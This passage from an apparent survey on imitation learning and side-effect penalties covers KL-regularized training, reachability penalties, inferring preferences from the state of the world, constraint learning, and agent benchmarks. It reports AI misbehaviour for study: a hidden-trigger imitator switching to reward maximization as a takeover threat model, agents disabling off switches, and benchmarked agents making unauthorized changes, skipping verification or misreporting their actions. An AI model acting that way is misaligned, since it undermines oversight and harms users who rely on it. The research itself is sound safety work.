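Recordings alone may not show which inputs matter, since the light and the pedestrian can predict braking equally well. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or 1,024 for ten inputs. De Haan and colleagues train a single network with randomly chosen inputs hidden, so that it can act on any subset. They then either try different subsets in the environment and compare the rewards, or ask the demonstrator what to do in states where the subsets lead to different actions. The second method needed far fewer questions than DAgger.

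### Repeating the last action

The most common form of causal confusion is the *copycat problem*, in which the clone learns to repeat what the demonstrator just did. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds, while a camera takes ten pictures a second. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the demonstrator at 599 of the 600 steps. It is wrong only when the light turns green, so when it controls the car, the car never sets off.

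Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, looked for this in six simulated robots. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. If a clone were just repeating itself, its actions would be easier to predict than the demonstrator's. The clones' actions were easier to predict for all six robots. On the humanoid, the prediction error was 0.018 for the clone and 0.693 for the demonstrator. The more predictable a clone was compared with its demonstrator, the less reward it tended to earn. Some clones of a running robot never started to move.

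The proposed remedy needs only the recordings. It trains a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trains the policy to make that prediction impossible. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove useful information, because the right action is often the same as the last one. So the second network also receives the current action as input, and the policy only has to remove information about the previous action that the current action doesn't already reveal. This improved performance considerably on a range of tasks.

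The problem hasn't gone away. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) took a strong driving model trained on real traffic and gave the car new destinations without changing its recent past. The model completed 51% of the original trips but only 21% of the new ones. This comparison is a little unfair, since the model followed the path it rated most likely, regardless of the destination. When it instead followed whichever predicted path ended nearest to the destination, it completed 31% of the new trips. The new trips were also harder, so copying isn't the only reason for the drop.

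Adding reinforcement learning raised completion on the new trips from 31% to 50% and cut the share of trips on which the car got stuck from 45% to 1%. But collisions rose from 16% to 22%, and the share of trips on which the car left the road rose from 9% to 27%, even though the reward penalized both. The clone often failed by doing nothing, which was safer than colliding or leaving the road.

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), Guo, Dong and colleagues found a version of causal confusion in a system for correcting robots. A large model proposes a movement, and a small network learns from a human operator what to add to it. Suppose the model proposes 5 millimeters to the right and the operator moves 2, so the correction is 2 − 5 = −3. If the small network receives the 5 as an input, it can subtract that number exactly, but it still has to learn the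 operator's whole movement. Guo and colleagues prove that the task is then equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, which a small network can't do well with a few corrections.

In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Success fell to 40.0% when a small network that received the proposed movement was added, but rose to 95.0% when that network was given only the movement's size. The cause is a little different from the brake light case, because the misleading input is part of the answer. More data wouldn't remove the shortcut.

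### Copying the demonstrator's faults

Even a perfect clone copies the demonstrator's mistakes. Guo and colleagues noticed that their operators slowed down for fine adjustments, and the network learned to be slow too. When the researchers kept the operator's path but restored the large model's step length, success rose from 77.5% to the 95.0% reported above.

If programmers sometimes cheat by writing code that only handles the test cases, a model trained on their work will learn to do so sometimes too. But plain cloning doesn't tend to make such shortcuts more common. If a demonstrator drives through the vase in one crossing out of ten, its clone will do so about as often, whereas a robot rewarded for speed would learn to do it every time.

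### Staying close to the demonstrator

Developers often try to combine the advantages of both forms. They start with a policy π₀ that imitates people, then train it on outcomes with a penalty for moving away from π₀. The agent maximizes

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *r* is the total reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of log(π/π₀) over what the new policy does. If π₀ gives something a probability of 1%, making it certain costs log 100 ≈ 4.6. (With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat.)

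If there are only a few possible outcomes, the best policy gives each a probability proportional to π₀ · e^(r/β). In the toy room, suppose π₀ goes through the vase 10% of the time and takes the detour 90% of the time, and the rewards are 6 and 4 respectively. Without the penalty, the robot would break the vase every time. With β = 1, the odds of breaking it are (1/9) · e² ≈ 0.82, so the robot breaks it 45% of the time. With β = 5, this falls to 14%.

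If π₀ never breaks the vase, the formula gives breaking it a probability of zero, whatever the rewards are. This is the best argument for the penalty, but not every measure of distance has this property. Cohen and colleagues show that if designers limit *total variation distance*, roughly the amount of probability that moves, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward. Designers don't want this when the reward is flawed, and it would happen even if π₀ were a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

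The penalty protects less against bad behavior that π₀ sometimes shows already. Before training, the drawer robot opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts. Luo and colleagues found that these failures grew with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint, and that gentler training only slowed the increase.

Cohen and colleagues raise another objection that applies even if the demonstrator never misbehaves. The penalty measures distance from a *model* of the demonstrator, and a sensible model doesn't give something zero probability just because it doesn't appear in the demonstrations. Suppose a person never cheats, the model gives cheating a probability of 5%, and the trained agent cheats 5% of the time. The agent's divergence from the model is then zero, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

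In unfamiliar situations, this gap can be large enough to allow almost anything. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose a program fits the recordings, and a second program is identical except for an added clause, "if a certain event happens, start maximizing reward." If the event has never happened, the second program fits the recordings just as well. If the clause adds 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent can then wait for the event and switch to maximizing reward while diverging from the imitator by a total of about log(1,000,000) ≈ 14 nats, however long it continues afterwards.

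More recordings barely help. They rule out clauses about events that have now happened, but there is nearly always some other simple event that hasn't. As recordings are added, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

The silent teacher shows something similar in a real language model. Cohen and colleagues had capped its KL at 20 nats for the whole conversation. The teacher used much of this on the first few silent turns, and further silence added very little KL because the original model also expects more empty turns once a transcript contains several. With a cap of 10 nats, the teacher couldn't stay completely silent but still moved a long way toward it. Making something certain takes 10 nats if the original model gives it a probability of 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even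 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. Empty turns were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total cap, so a low average KL per word is not reassuring.

The experiment included only a few training runs, and silence is very different from the AI takeover that the theorem is meant to warn about. Real networks also aren't ideal imitators. But the experiment shows that a cap on KL can allow behavior that people would hardly ever produce.

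As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one model gives probability 0.9 to going north and 0.1 to going through the vase, while another gives probability 1 to going north. The lowest values are 0.9 and 0, which leaves a probability of 0.1 that the robot asks for help. As long as the true description of the demonstrator is among the models, staying close to this imitator means staying at least as close to the demonstrator.

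*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which introduced this imitator, proves that it needs only limited help and that events that are extremely unlikely when the demonstrator is in charge remain unlikely when the imitator is. Nobody had a practical way to compute the imitator when Cohen and colleagues proposed basing a penalty on it. They suggest that a group of separately trained networks might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the networks might overlook the same possibility.

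## How does each form treat side effects that nobody mentioned?

A robot might break a vase on its way to the door when its trainers wrote down what they wanted but didn't mention the vase. The robot may not be exploiting anything, whereas the silent teacher exploited a score that its trainers had chosen.

Designers who want to prevent side effects have to specify everything an action shouldn't change. This resembles the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The frame problem is how to specify what an action doesn't change without listing it all. A program that reasons about a move north needs a rule that the robot's row changes, but it also needs a way to infer that the vase stays whole, the lamp stays on and the carpet stays blue. With 10 actions and 100 facts about the room, there are 1,000 combinations of action and fact, and in nearly all of them the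 action doesn't change the fact.

If the target specifies only the robot's position, it doesn't protect the vase. Specifying every detail of the room protects the vase, but a robot that took that target literally would also prevent harmless changes, such as the clock's hands moving, and useful ones, such as somebody eating lunch.

### A price for lasting changes

Instead of choosing in advance which details count, designers can charge the agent for its effects on the world, whatever they are. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

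r − β · d(s, s′)

Here *r* is the task reward, *s* is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a *baseline* state, *d* measures the difference between the two states, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

The crudest measure of difference is the distance between the two states, which charges for every change, however harmless. *Relative reachability* charges only for lost possibilities:

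d(s, s′) = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states *x*. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the agent could get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it couldn't.

In the toy room, the robot can reach all 29 states at the start. Once it has broken the vase, it can reach only the 15 in which the vase is broken, so d = 14/29 ≈ 0.48. The detour incurs no penalty because all 29 states stay within reach. Suppose β is 5 and the penalty applies once, when the vase breaks. The short route then earns 6 − 2.4 = 3.6 and the detour earns 4, so the robot takes the detour even though nobody mentioned the vase.

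Relative reachability penalizes side effects rather than forbidding them, so an agent can still make an omelette if the reward outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs. Older safety methods often required the agent to be able to return to its starting state, which rules out making omelettes. Turning that requirement into a penalty doesn't help much, since the penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to push a box out of its way. Under the older penalty, the agent couldn't restore the exact starting state whichever way it pushed, so it always received the full penalty and took the quickest way, which jammed the box in a corner. With relative reachability, it pushed the box somewhere the box could still be moved.

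### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can cause bad behavior. In another of these tests, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, in which the sushi was uneaten, relative reachability made the agent take the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it.

The agent can instead compare the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But if the task is to save a vase that is about to fall off the end of the belt, the vase would have broken without the agent. An intact vase therefore counts as a deviation, and the agent may incur a penalty for it at every step. Agents with this baseline often took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back on.

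A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is penalized for each change only once, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. Relative reachability with this baseline passed the sushi, vase and box tests.

However, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give an example where the stepwise baseline fails. A robot has to open the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. The robot is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the robot did nothing, so the robot has no incentive to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with inaction from the start instead.

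Closing a door it opened and putting a vase it rescued back on the conveyor belt both return the world to how it would have been without the robot. People want the robot to close the door but not to put the vase back, and a baseline alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Doing nothing can also be a strange standard. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash that would spill the passenger's coffee anyway, so the car isn't penalized for spilling it.

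### Keeping other goals within reach

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) penalize an agent for actions that change its ability to pursue other goals, a method they call *attainable utility preservation*. The penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is the sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| over a set of extra reward functions, where Qᵢ is the most the agent could earn from reward function *i* afterwards. In small grid worlds, five random reward functions were enough to prevent side effects, presumably because an action like breaking a vase affects many goals at once.

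The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch doesn't lose any abilities. A penalty on losses alone therefore gives the agent no reason to leave the switch on, and it didn't stop the agent in the experiments. An ordinary learning agent failed three of five tests by pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling its off switch. With the full penalty and an accurate model for planning ahead, the agent passed all five.

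But penalizing gains in ability also discourages useful changes. A robot that unlocks a cupboard because someone asked it to is penalized because it can now do more than before. The weight on the penalty also matters. In these tests, reaching the goal ended the episode and with it the agent's ability to do anything else, so the agent never finished the task when the weight was above 1.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue for protecting these possibilities because people may want the agent to do something else later. Their agent gets a bonus for still being able to complete a randomly chosen future task, such as putting flowers in the vase. This bonus alone makes the agent take the customer's sushi, since some future tasks might need it. They therefore count a future task only to the extent that it would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing. In worlds without randomness,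 this gives the same incentives as relative reachability measured against inaction from the start.

The bonus can be calculated exactly only in tiny worlds, and a neural network that approximated it was less reliable. In a puzzle with three boxes, the agent still caused an average of 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 without the bonus. Ignoring tasks that inaction would have made impossible reduced interference in the sushi restaurant from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per attempt.

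Penalties are easier to apply when someone can name the harm. In *RLVP* (2026), a penalty on checkable actions cut an agent's destructive actions sixfold compared with training on outcomes alone, and the agent also issued more productive commands. The penalty in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) cut the share of risky favors that harmed an absent team from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also lowered the share of favors agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

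### What an intact vase reveals

General penalties can't distinguish an irreversible change that people want from one they don't. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) looks for that information in the state of the world when the robot starts operating. By then, people have usually arranged things to suit themselves. If Alice walks through a room every day and a vase in her path is still whole, she has probably been avoiding it. So the starting state is also an example of what people want, even though nobody chose it as one.

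A small case shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose Alice had three equally short routes across a room, and one of them went through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she picks a route at random, so the vase survives with probability 2/3. If she does care, it survives for certain. Starting from even odds, an intact vase raises the probability that she cares to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 0.6

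Each further independent case multiplies the odds by 1.5. After five rooms with intact vases, the odds are 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. If only one route in 100 had gone through the vase, a single intact vase would have raised the probability to 50.3%.

The full method, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* (RLSP), considers every trajectory that Alice could have followed to the observed state. It assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of broken vases, and that she acts as in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It then finds the weights θ that maximize

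P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(trajectory | θ)

where s₀ is the observed state and the sum covers all the trajectories that end there. The robot adds this inferred reward to the reward for its task.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds where the stated reward usually left out something Alice cared about:

| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
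|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to collect | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

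In the train test, the robot penalized for any change immediately stepped on the train and broke it, which kept its position the same. RLSP can use the known dynamics to infer that the train moves by itself, so its position is not evidence of what Alice wants. In the apple test, the stated reward was zero. RLSP inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples there, and the robot kept picking them.

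The battery test shows the difference between the methods most clearly. A toy train stops after ten steps unless someone gives it a new battery. Alice started with two batteries, and when the robot arrives, one is left and the train is running. The stated reward includes keeping the train running in the easy version, but in the hard version it covers only reaching a door. Both penalties treat using up the last battery as a side effect, so in the hard version the robot lets the train stop. RLSP infers that Alice used a battery to keep the train going, so the robot delivers the last one before it settles at the door.

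It also infers that she dislikes having batteries around, because one state can't show whether she wanted a running train or fewer batteries. The mistake is harmless in this room.

RLSP fails with the far-away vase for the same reason that one route in 100 is weak evidence. The vase is nowhere near Alice's route, so it would be intact whether or not she cared about it, and the robot drives through it. If the robot doesn't know where Alice started, it has to consider that she might have started at the other door, where her shortest route would have gone through the vase, so it learns to avoid the vase. The robot does better here because it knows less, but that is partly luck, and it still wouldn't protect a vase that was out of everyone's way.

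The method also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. An overestimate still supports the right conclusions about what to avoid, since a vase that stays intact for longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoided breaking it. But an overestimate weakens the inferences about what to do, because someone who collected only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted apples very much.

Some preferences leave no such evidence. People need oxygen in the atmosphere, but nobody put it there, so RLSP wouldn't infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues also doubt that a robot should always pick up tasks from its surroundings, because it might do those instead of what Alice asked for.

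### From one state back to the past

RLSP needs a list of features and a world small enough for a computer to consider every possible past. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced much of this with neural networks. One network learns features from the agent's experience. Two others learn to run time backward, by guessing which action led to a state and what the state before it was. The computer then repeats three steps:

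1. Simulate backward from the observed state.
2. From the earlier state this reaches, simulate forward with a policy trained on the current guess about the reward.
3. Raise the reward for features that are more common in the backward runs, and lower it for those more common in the forward runs.

Suppose the current guess is that Alice likes broken vases. The backward runs contain a whole vase, because a broken one couldn't have become whole again. The vase breaks in the forward runs, so the computer lowers the reward for broken vases.

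The method learned to balance a simulated two-legged "cheetah" on its front leg from a single state showing that pose. It balanced fairly well, although the cheetah sometimes fell over. The method also learned a reward from ten states of a cheetah running forward, and the resulting policy scored 6,917, compared with 13,236 for a policy trained on the true reward.

Lindner and colleagues also tested a simpler method, close to plain state matching, that rewards the agent for having features like those of the observed states. It outscored the full method at running backward, 12,829 to 7,917, but failed to teach the agent to balance on one leg. In the battery room, it discouraged using up batteries because, without simulating the past, it couldn't infer that the missing battery had been put to good use.

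For the grid worlds, the researchers had to supply the features by hand, since nothing about a door's square would make a network single it out. The robot then behaved as it had with the original method, and it still learned nothing about the far-away vase. The method also isn't ready for a real house. It needs a simulator, because the rewards it learned with a learned forward model didn't work in the actual environment. It also looks back only ten steps, because errors in the backward model accumulate. If people go near a vase only once a day, the robot could learn very little from ten steps about whether they care about it.

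### Why a detour is better evidence

We don't necessarily learn more from watching Alice cross the room than from checking the vase afterward. In the case with three equally short routes, suppose we see her take one of the two safe ones. She takes that particular route with probability 1/2 if she cares about the vase and 1/3 if she doesn't, so the odds are again 3 to 2 that she cares.

A detour is stronger evidence because it takes her extra moves. Suppose the only routes are four moves through the vase and six moves around it, each move lowers her reward by 1, and she follows the entropy model with α = 1. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes the longer route with probability e⁻² / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.12. If she does, assume she always takes it. Seeing one detour then raises the probability that she cares from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.12) ≈ 89%, about as much as five intact vases did in the earlier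 case. An intact vase would be just as informative if the robot knew that she had crossed the room and had only these two routes, but a demonstration shows the robot her route directly.

A behavioral clone copies the demonstrator's actions without making this inference. It avoids whatever the demonstrator took care to avoid, but it also repeats the demonstrator's own side effects, such as muddy tracks on the carpet. If the demonstrator never went near the fish tank in the next room, the recordings contain no examples of how to behave around it.

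Inferring a reward doesn't solve that last problem. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) write that it is unclear how well agents can learn to avoid side effects in general from human oversight, which for them includes demonstrations. They expect it to depend on how varied the situations are, and they think a built-in penalty for side effects would be more reliable. Demonstrations and a penalty can also be used together, with the penalty covering whatever the demonstrations don't.

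### Inferring what is off limits

People often follow a rule against breaking vases rather than weighing a broken vase against two extra moves. *Constraint inference* is a way to find such rules, which hold whatever the reward. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume that the learner knows the dynamics and the ordinary reward, such as −1 for each move. They then look for the additional rule that makes the demonstrations most probable.

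With the two routes above, the detour has a probability of 0.12 if there are no rules. A rule against entering the vase's square eliminates the short route and raises the detour's probability to 1. A rule against entering the southeast corner wouldn't affect either route, so it doesn't help explain the detour. The best rule eliminates the behaviors with the highest total probability without eliminating any demonstration. If there are no limits on the rules, the best one is always a ban on everything the demonstrator didn't do, which amounts to copying the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one simple rule at a time and stop when the next one barely improves the fit.

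*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another option, which is to subtract a penalty for the size of the rule set.

To test the method on people, Scobee and Sastry divided a floor into one-foot squares and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They had learned the ordinary reward from walks across the empty floor. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares as forbidden, but ruling those out made visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three free squares as forbidden. In simulation, such false rules became rarer with more demonstrations.

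Like RLSP, the method can miss a rule against something demonstrators would rarely do anyway. In a simulated grid, it didn't infer that one diagonal move was forbidden, because the move led away from the goal and hardly anyone would have made it. It also requires demonstrations with no violations. If the demonstrator goes around the vase nine times and through it once, the method can't infer a rule against breaking it, whereas inverse reinforcement learning would still infer that the demonstrator dislikes broken vases.

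It also matters whether a rule refers to a place or an object. In the toy room, "never enter (3, 2)" and "never break the vase" rule out the same routes, so no demonstration there can distinguish them. If someone then moves the vase, a robot with the first rule will avoid an empty square and may break the vase.

A constraint and a reward can also explain the same behavior. A demonstrator who goes north may be obeying a rule about the vase or may like the carpet there. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that researchers generally deal with this by assuming the reward is known and looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data.

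### Learning the limits without breaking them

For larger problems, a neural network can replace the list of rules. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's formulation, and later methods in this family alternate between improving a policy and updating the constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a version that resembles GAIL. A policy maximizes the known reward within the current constraint, and then a classifier learns to distinguish the states the policy visits from those the demonstrator visits. In the toy room, the first policy drives through the vase. Because the demonstrator never visits that square, the classifier marks it as off limits, and the next policy goes around it.

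If the robot learns this way in a real room, it has to break a vase to learn that it shouldn't. A leading alternative learns from recordings alone, but it needs recordings of behavior that may violate the constraint, so making them still puts vases at risk.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, simulate violations only in a learned model. They train a network on safe demonstrations to predict the dynamics, then look for small changes to each demonstrated path that would have earned more reward. If the demonstrator could have taken a more rewarding path but didn't, that path probably broke a constraint, so it serves as an example of a violation.

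They combine this with a test from optimization theory, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. One of these conditions is

λ · c(s, a) = 0

where *c* is negative when the agent is safely inside the limit and zero exactly at the limit, and λ ≥ 0 measures how hard the limit pushes back against the reward. So λ can be positive only at the limit. Suppose a demonstrator who wants the shortest path curves around the vase and always stays 30 centimeters away. A straighter path would earn more, so something must be pushing back, and the limit must be right there, at 30 centimeters.

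In simulations that included complex robots, the method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that learn from recordings, and it produced safer policies. It also used less data, and all of that data was safe.

The source of each demonstration also matters. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that methods that take whatever demonstrations they get may need a great many. The paper presents a method that seeks out informative demonstrations and tests it on a simulated drone and a real robot arm with seven joints.

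The learner can draw the wrong conclusions from imagined shortcuts if its reward is wrong. Zhang and colleagues mainly assume that the learner knows the reward and that the demonstrator pursues it nearly perfectly. If the demonstrator went north because the carpet is nicer and the reward leaves out the carpet, the learner will find a shorter path through the middle of the room and conclude that the middle is off limits. The robot will then take the long way around even after someone has removed the vase. The shortcuts also stay close to the demonstrated paths, where the learned dynamics are reliable, so the learner can't use them to find out anything about the fish tank in the next room.

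## What do software agents do on the way to a correct final state?

Agents that edit email, calendars or databases work on digital records, so a computer can list everything they did and everything they changed. These agents are therefore useful for comparing checks on results with checks on behavior. The agents here are language models that call *tools*, commands such as "send this email" or "cancel this event". The *trace* is the full record of a run, including the messages, the tool calls and the tools' responses.

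### One canceled meeting, four checks

Suppose a team meets every Tuesday for ten weeks, and a user asks an agent to cancel the fourth meeting. The company also requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before it cancels anything. There are four common ways to check the agent's work:

- **Named fields:** a program tests only the fields that the task mentions. The run passes if the status of the fourth meeting is "canceled".
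- **Whole state:** a program compares all the records before and after the run. The run passes if the fourth meeting's status is the only thing that changed.
- **Reference sequence:** someone writes down a correct list of tool calls, such as "open the series" and "cancel the fourth meeting". The run passes if the agent's calls match the list.
- **Trace rules:** a program or a language model tests the trace against rules. Here the only rule is to get confirmation before canceling.

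These are the results for four possible runs:

| What the agent does | Named fields | Whole state | Reference sequence | Trace rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the series, asks, cancels the fourth meeting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Opens the series, asks, cancels all ten meetings | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Opens the series, cancels the fourth meeting without asking | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
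| Searches by date, asks, cancels the fourth meeting | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The named-fields check passes every run. The reference sequence contains only tool calls, so matching against it doesn't show whether the agent asked first, and it rejects the agent that found the meeting in a different way. The agent that canceled all ten meetings did ask first, so it broke no rule on the list.

Whole-state checks need a way to specify what should stay the same. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), the task's author lists the expected changes, and any other insertion, deletion or edit counts as a failure. This is a short answer to the frame problem, and it works because a database contains a finite list of facts. Some harmless details, such as the random ID of a new record, vary between correct runs. The method in *AgentSkiller* (2026) therefore compares the agent's changes with those in a correct run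 and matches records by content instead of ID.

### Doing the task and something else

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a goal condition and a list of the changes the user has authorized. A program extracts every successful change from the agent's trace and removes the authorized ones, along with routine bookkeeping such as marking an answered email as read. Whatever remains is unauthorized. For example, if the user authorized cancelling only the fourth meeting in a series, and the agent cancels that meeting and then the whole series, the second cancellation counts as unauthorized.

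Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did each task once, for 2,211 runs in total. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs, and made an unauthorized change in 12.8% of those runs.

Most of that 12.8% comes from 45 ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the Q3 plan, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agent should ask which one, so the benchmark authorizes no changes and sets no goal condition. Every run on an ambiguous task therefore counts as meeting the goal, whatever the agent does. Agents made a change before asking in 192 of the 495 ambiguous runs, which are three quarters of the 252 runs that make up the 12.8%. On the other 156 tasks, 60 of the 1,477 runs that met the goal (4.1%) included an unauthorized change.

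The 4.1% figure better measures how often agents reach a *correct* state and also change something else, although forwarding the wrong email is a real mistake. Unauthorized changes were much more common when the agent failed. On the unambiguous tasks, 85 of the 239 runs that missed the goal (36%) included one. A test that checks only the goal therefore rejects more than half of the runs with unauthorized changes on those tasks, but it rejects them for missing the goal rather than for the changes.

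People can also disagree about what counts as unauthorized. In one task, a user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the eleven models also commented on a related support ticket. SABench counts the comment as unauthorized, but some users would welcome it. Three people judged 106 changes without seeing how the benchmark had classified them. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and the majority matched the benchmark's classification on 72 of those.

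Models that meet the goal about equally often can differ a lot in how often they make unauthorized changes. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. On a harder subset of tasks, the researchers told three models to ask before making any change that would reach outsiders or affect something the user hadn't named. This cut the rate of unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% but lowered the rate of meeting the goal by 13 to 17 percentage points, and a test that checked only the goal would detect only the second effect.

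SABench uses the trace, but it counts only changes to the records. A whole-state comparison that covered all three tools would find the same problems, except for changes the agent later undid.

### Changes outside the named fields

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, compared a check of named fields with a check of the whole state. Nine models repeatedly attempted tasks in a simulated company. In one task, the agent should stop and wait for a board to approve a change to the company's computer systems. The simulator's own test checks whether the agent reopened a related incident and whether the change is still at the same stage.

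Comparing the whole database revealed 58 cases of damage on this task. The 37 in which the agent had moved the change to another stage all failed the simulator's test. The agent had edited something else in the other 21, such as the description or the implementation plan, and these all passed.

Sometimes the database itself makes the extra change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent approved to mark an invoice as paid. The update succeeds, but it also triggers an automatic rule that adds a notification nobody approved. Reading the invoice back confirms the payment but doesn't show the notification. The agent's tool calls don't show it either, because the agent never requested it. Only a comparison of all the lasting changes reveals it.

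Checking a named field may mean checking the type of its value as well as its content. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes a case in which the agent's report looked correct and the only error was the type of a stored value. For example, a database might hold the text "12" where other programs require the number 12.

Whole-state checks also catch duplicates. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents ThinkingBox, a simulator with 507 business tasks whose checks accept any sequence of actions but reject missing, wrong or extra changes. If an employee wants to enroll in the remaining onboarding courses, a test of named fields might check only that the enrollments exist. ThinkingBox also fails an agent that enrolls the employee twice in the same course or closes the request too early. In its shopping tasks, it fails an agent that changes an unrelated customer's records.

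In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) compared snapshots of simulated email, calendar, document, file and chat services. On their 24 safety tasks, an agent that does nothing scores 0 and a harmful one can score as low as −1. With detailed instructions for using the services, agents succeeded in 39% to 64% of attempts at ordinary tasks and did something unsafe in 7% to 33% of attempts at safety tasks. The researchers designed the safety tasks to tempt agents into mistakes, so unsafe actions could be less common in everyday use.

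In one example, a user asked for a one-time cleanup of a mailbox, and Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent filters. A test that checked only whether the unwanted emails were gone could pass this run, even though the filters would keep sorting new mail.

### Correct records, broken rules

A whole-state check can't detect a missing confirmation, because the records are the same whether or not the agent asked for one. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, looked for such failures in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The simulator gives a perfect score if the final database and the agent's final communication are correct. Their program, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and check the agent's trace against them.

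Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 (83%) of its 58 traces with a perfect score. But many of the violations were trivial. By far the most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which Claude did 449 times across all its traces. In 11 cases it did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. In one of these, it correctly added $248 and $259.

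Other violations were more serious. In seven cases, another model, o4-mini, changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. If the customer was genuine, the final database would be the same as if the agent had checked. So the 83% shows that a correct outcome is weak evidence that an agent followed the rules, but it doesn't measure how often violations caused harm.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term *corrupt success* for a correct final state that the agent reached while breaking rules or misinforming the customer. They tested three models on similar airline and shopping tasks, with four attempts at each. GPT-5 then judged every attempt on six questions:

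- Did the agent's actions follow the company's policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did it do what it claimed to have done?
- Did it report prices, dates and other data correctly?
- Did it respect the customer's wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

An attempt counts as a clean success only if the benchmark passes it and all six answers are yes.

| Model | Shopping, success | Shopping, clean success | Airline, success | Airline, clean success |
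|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

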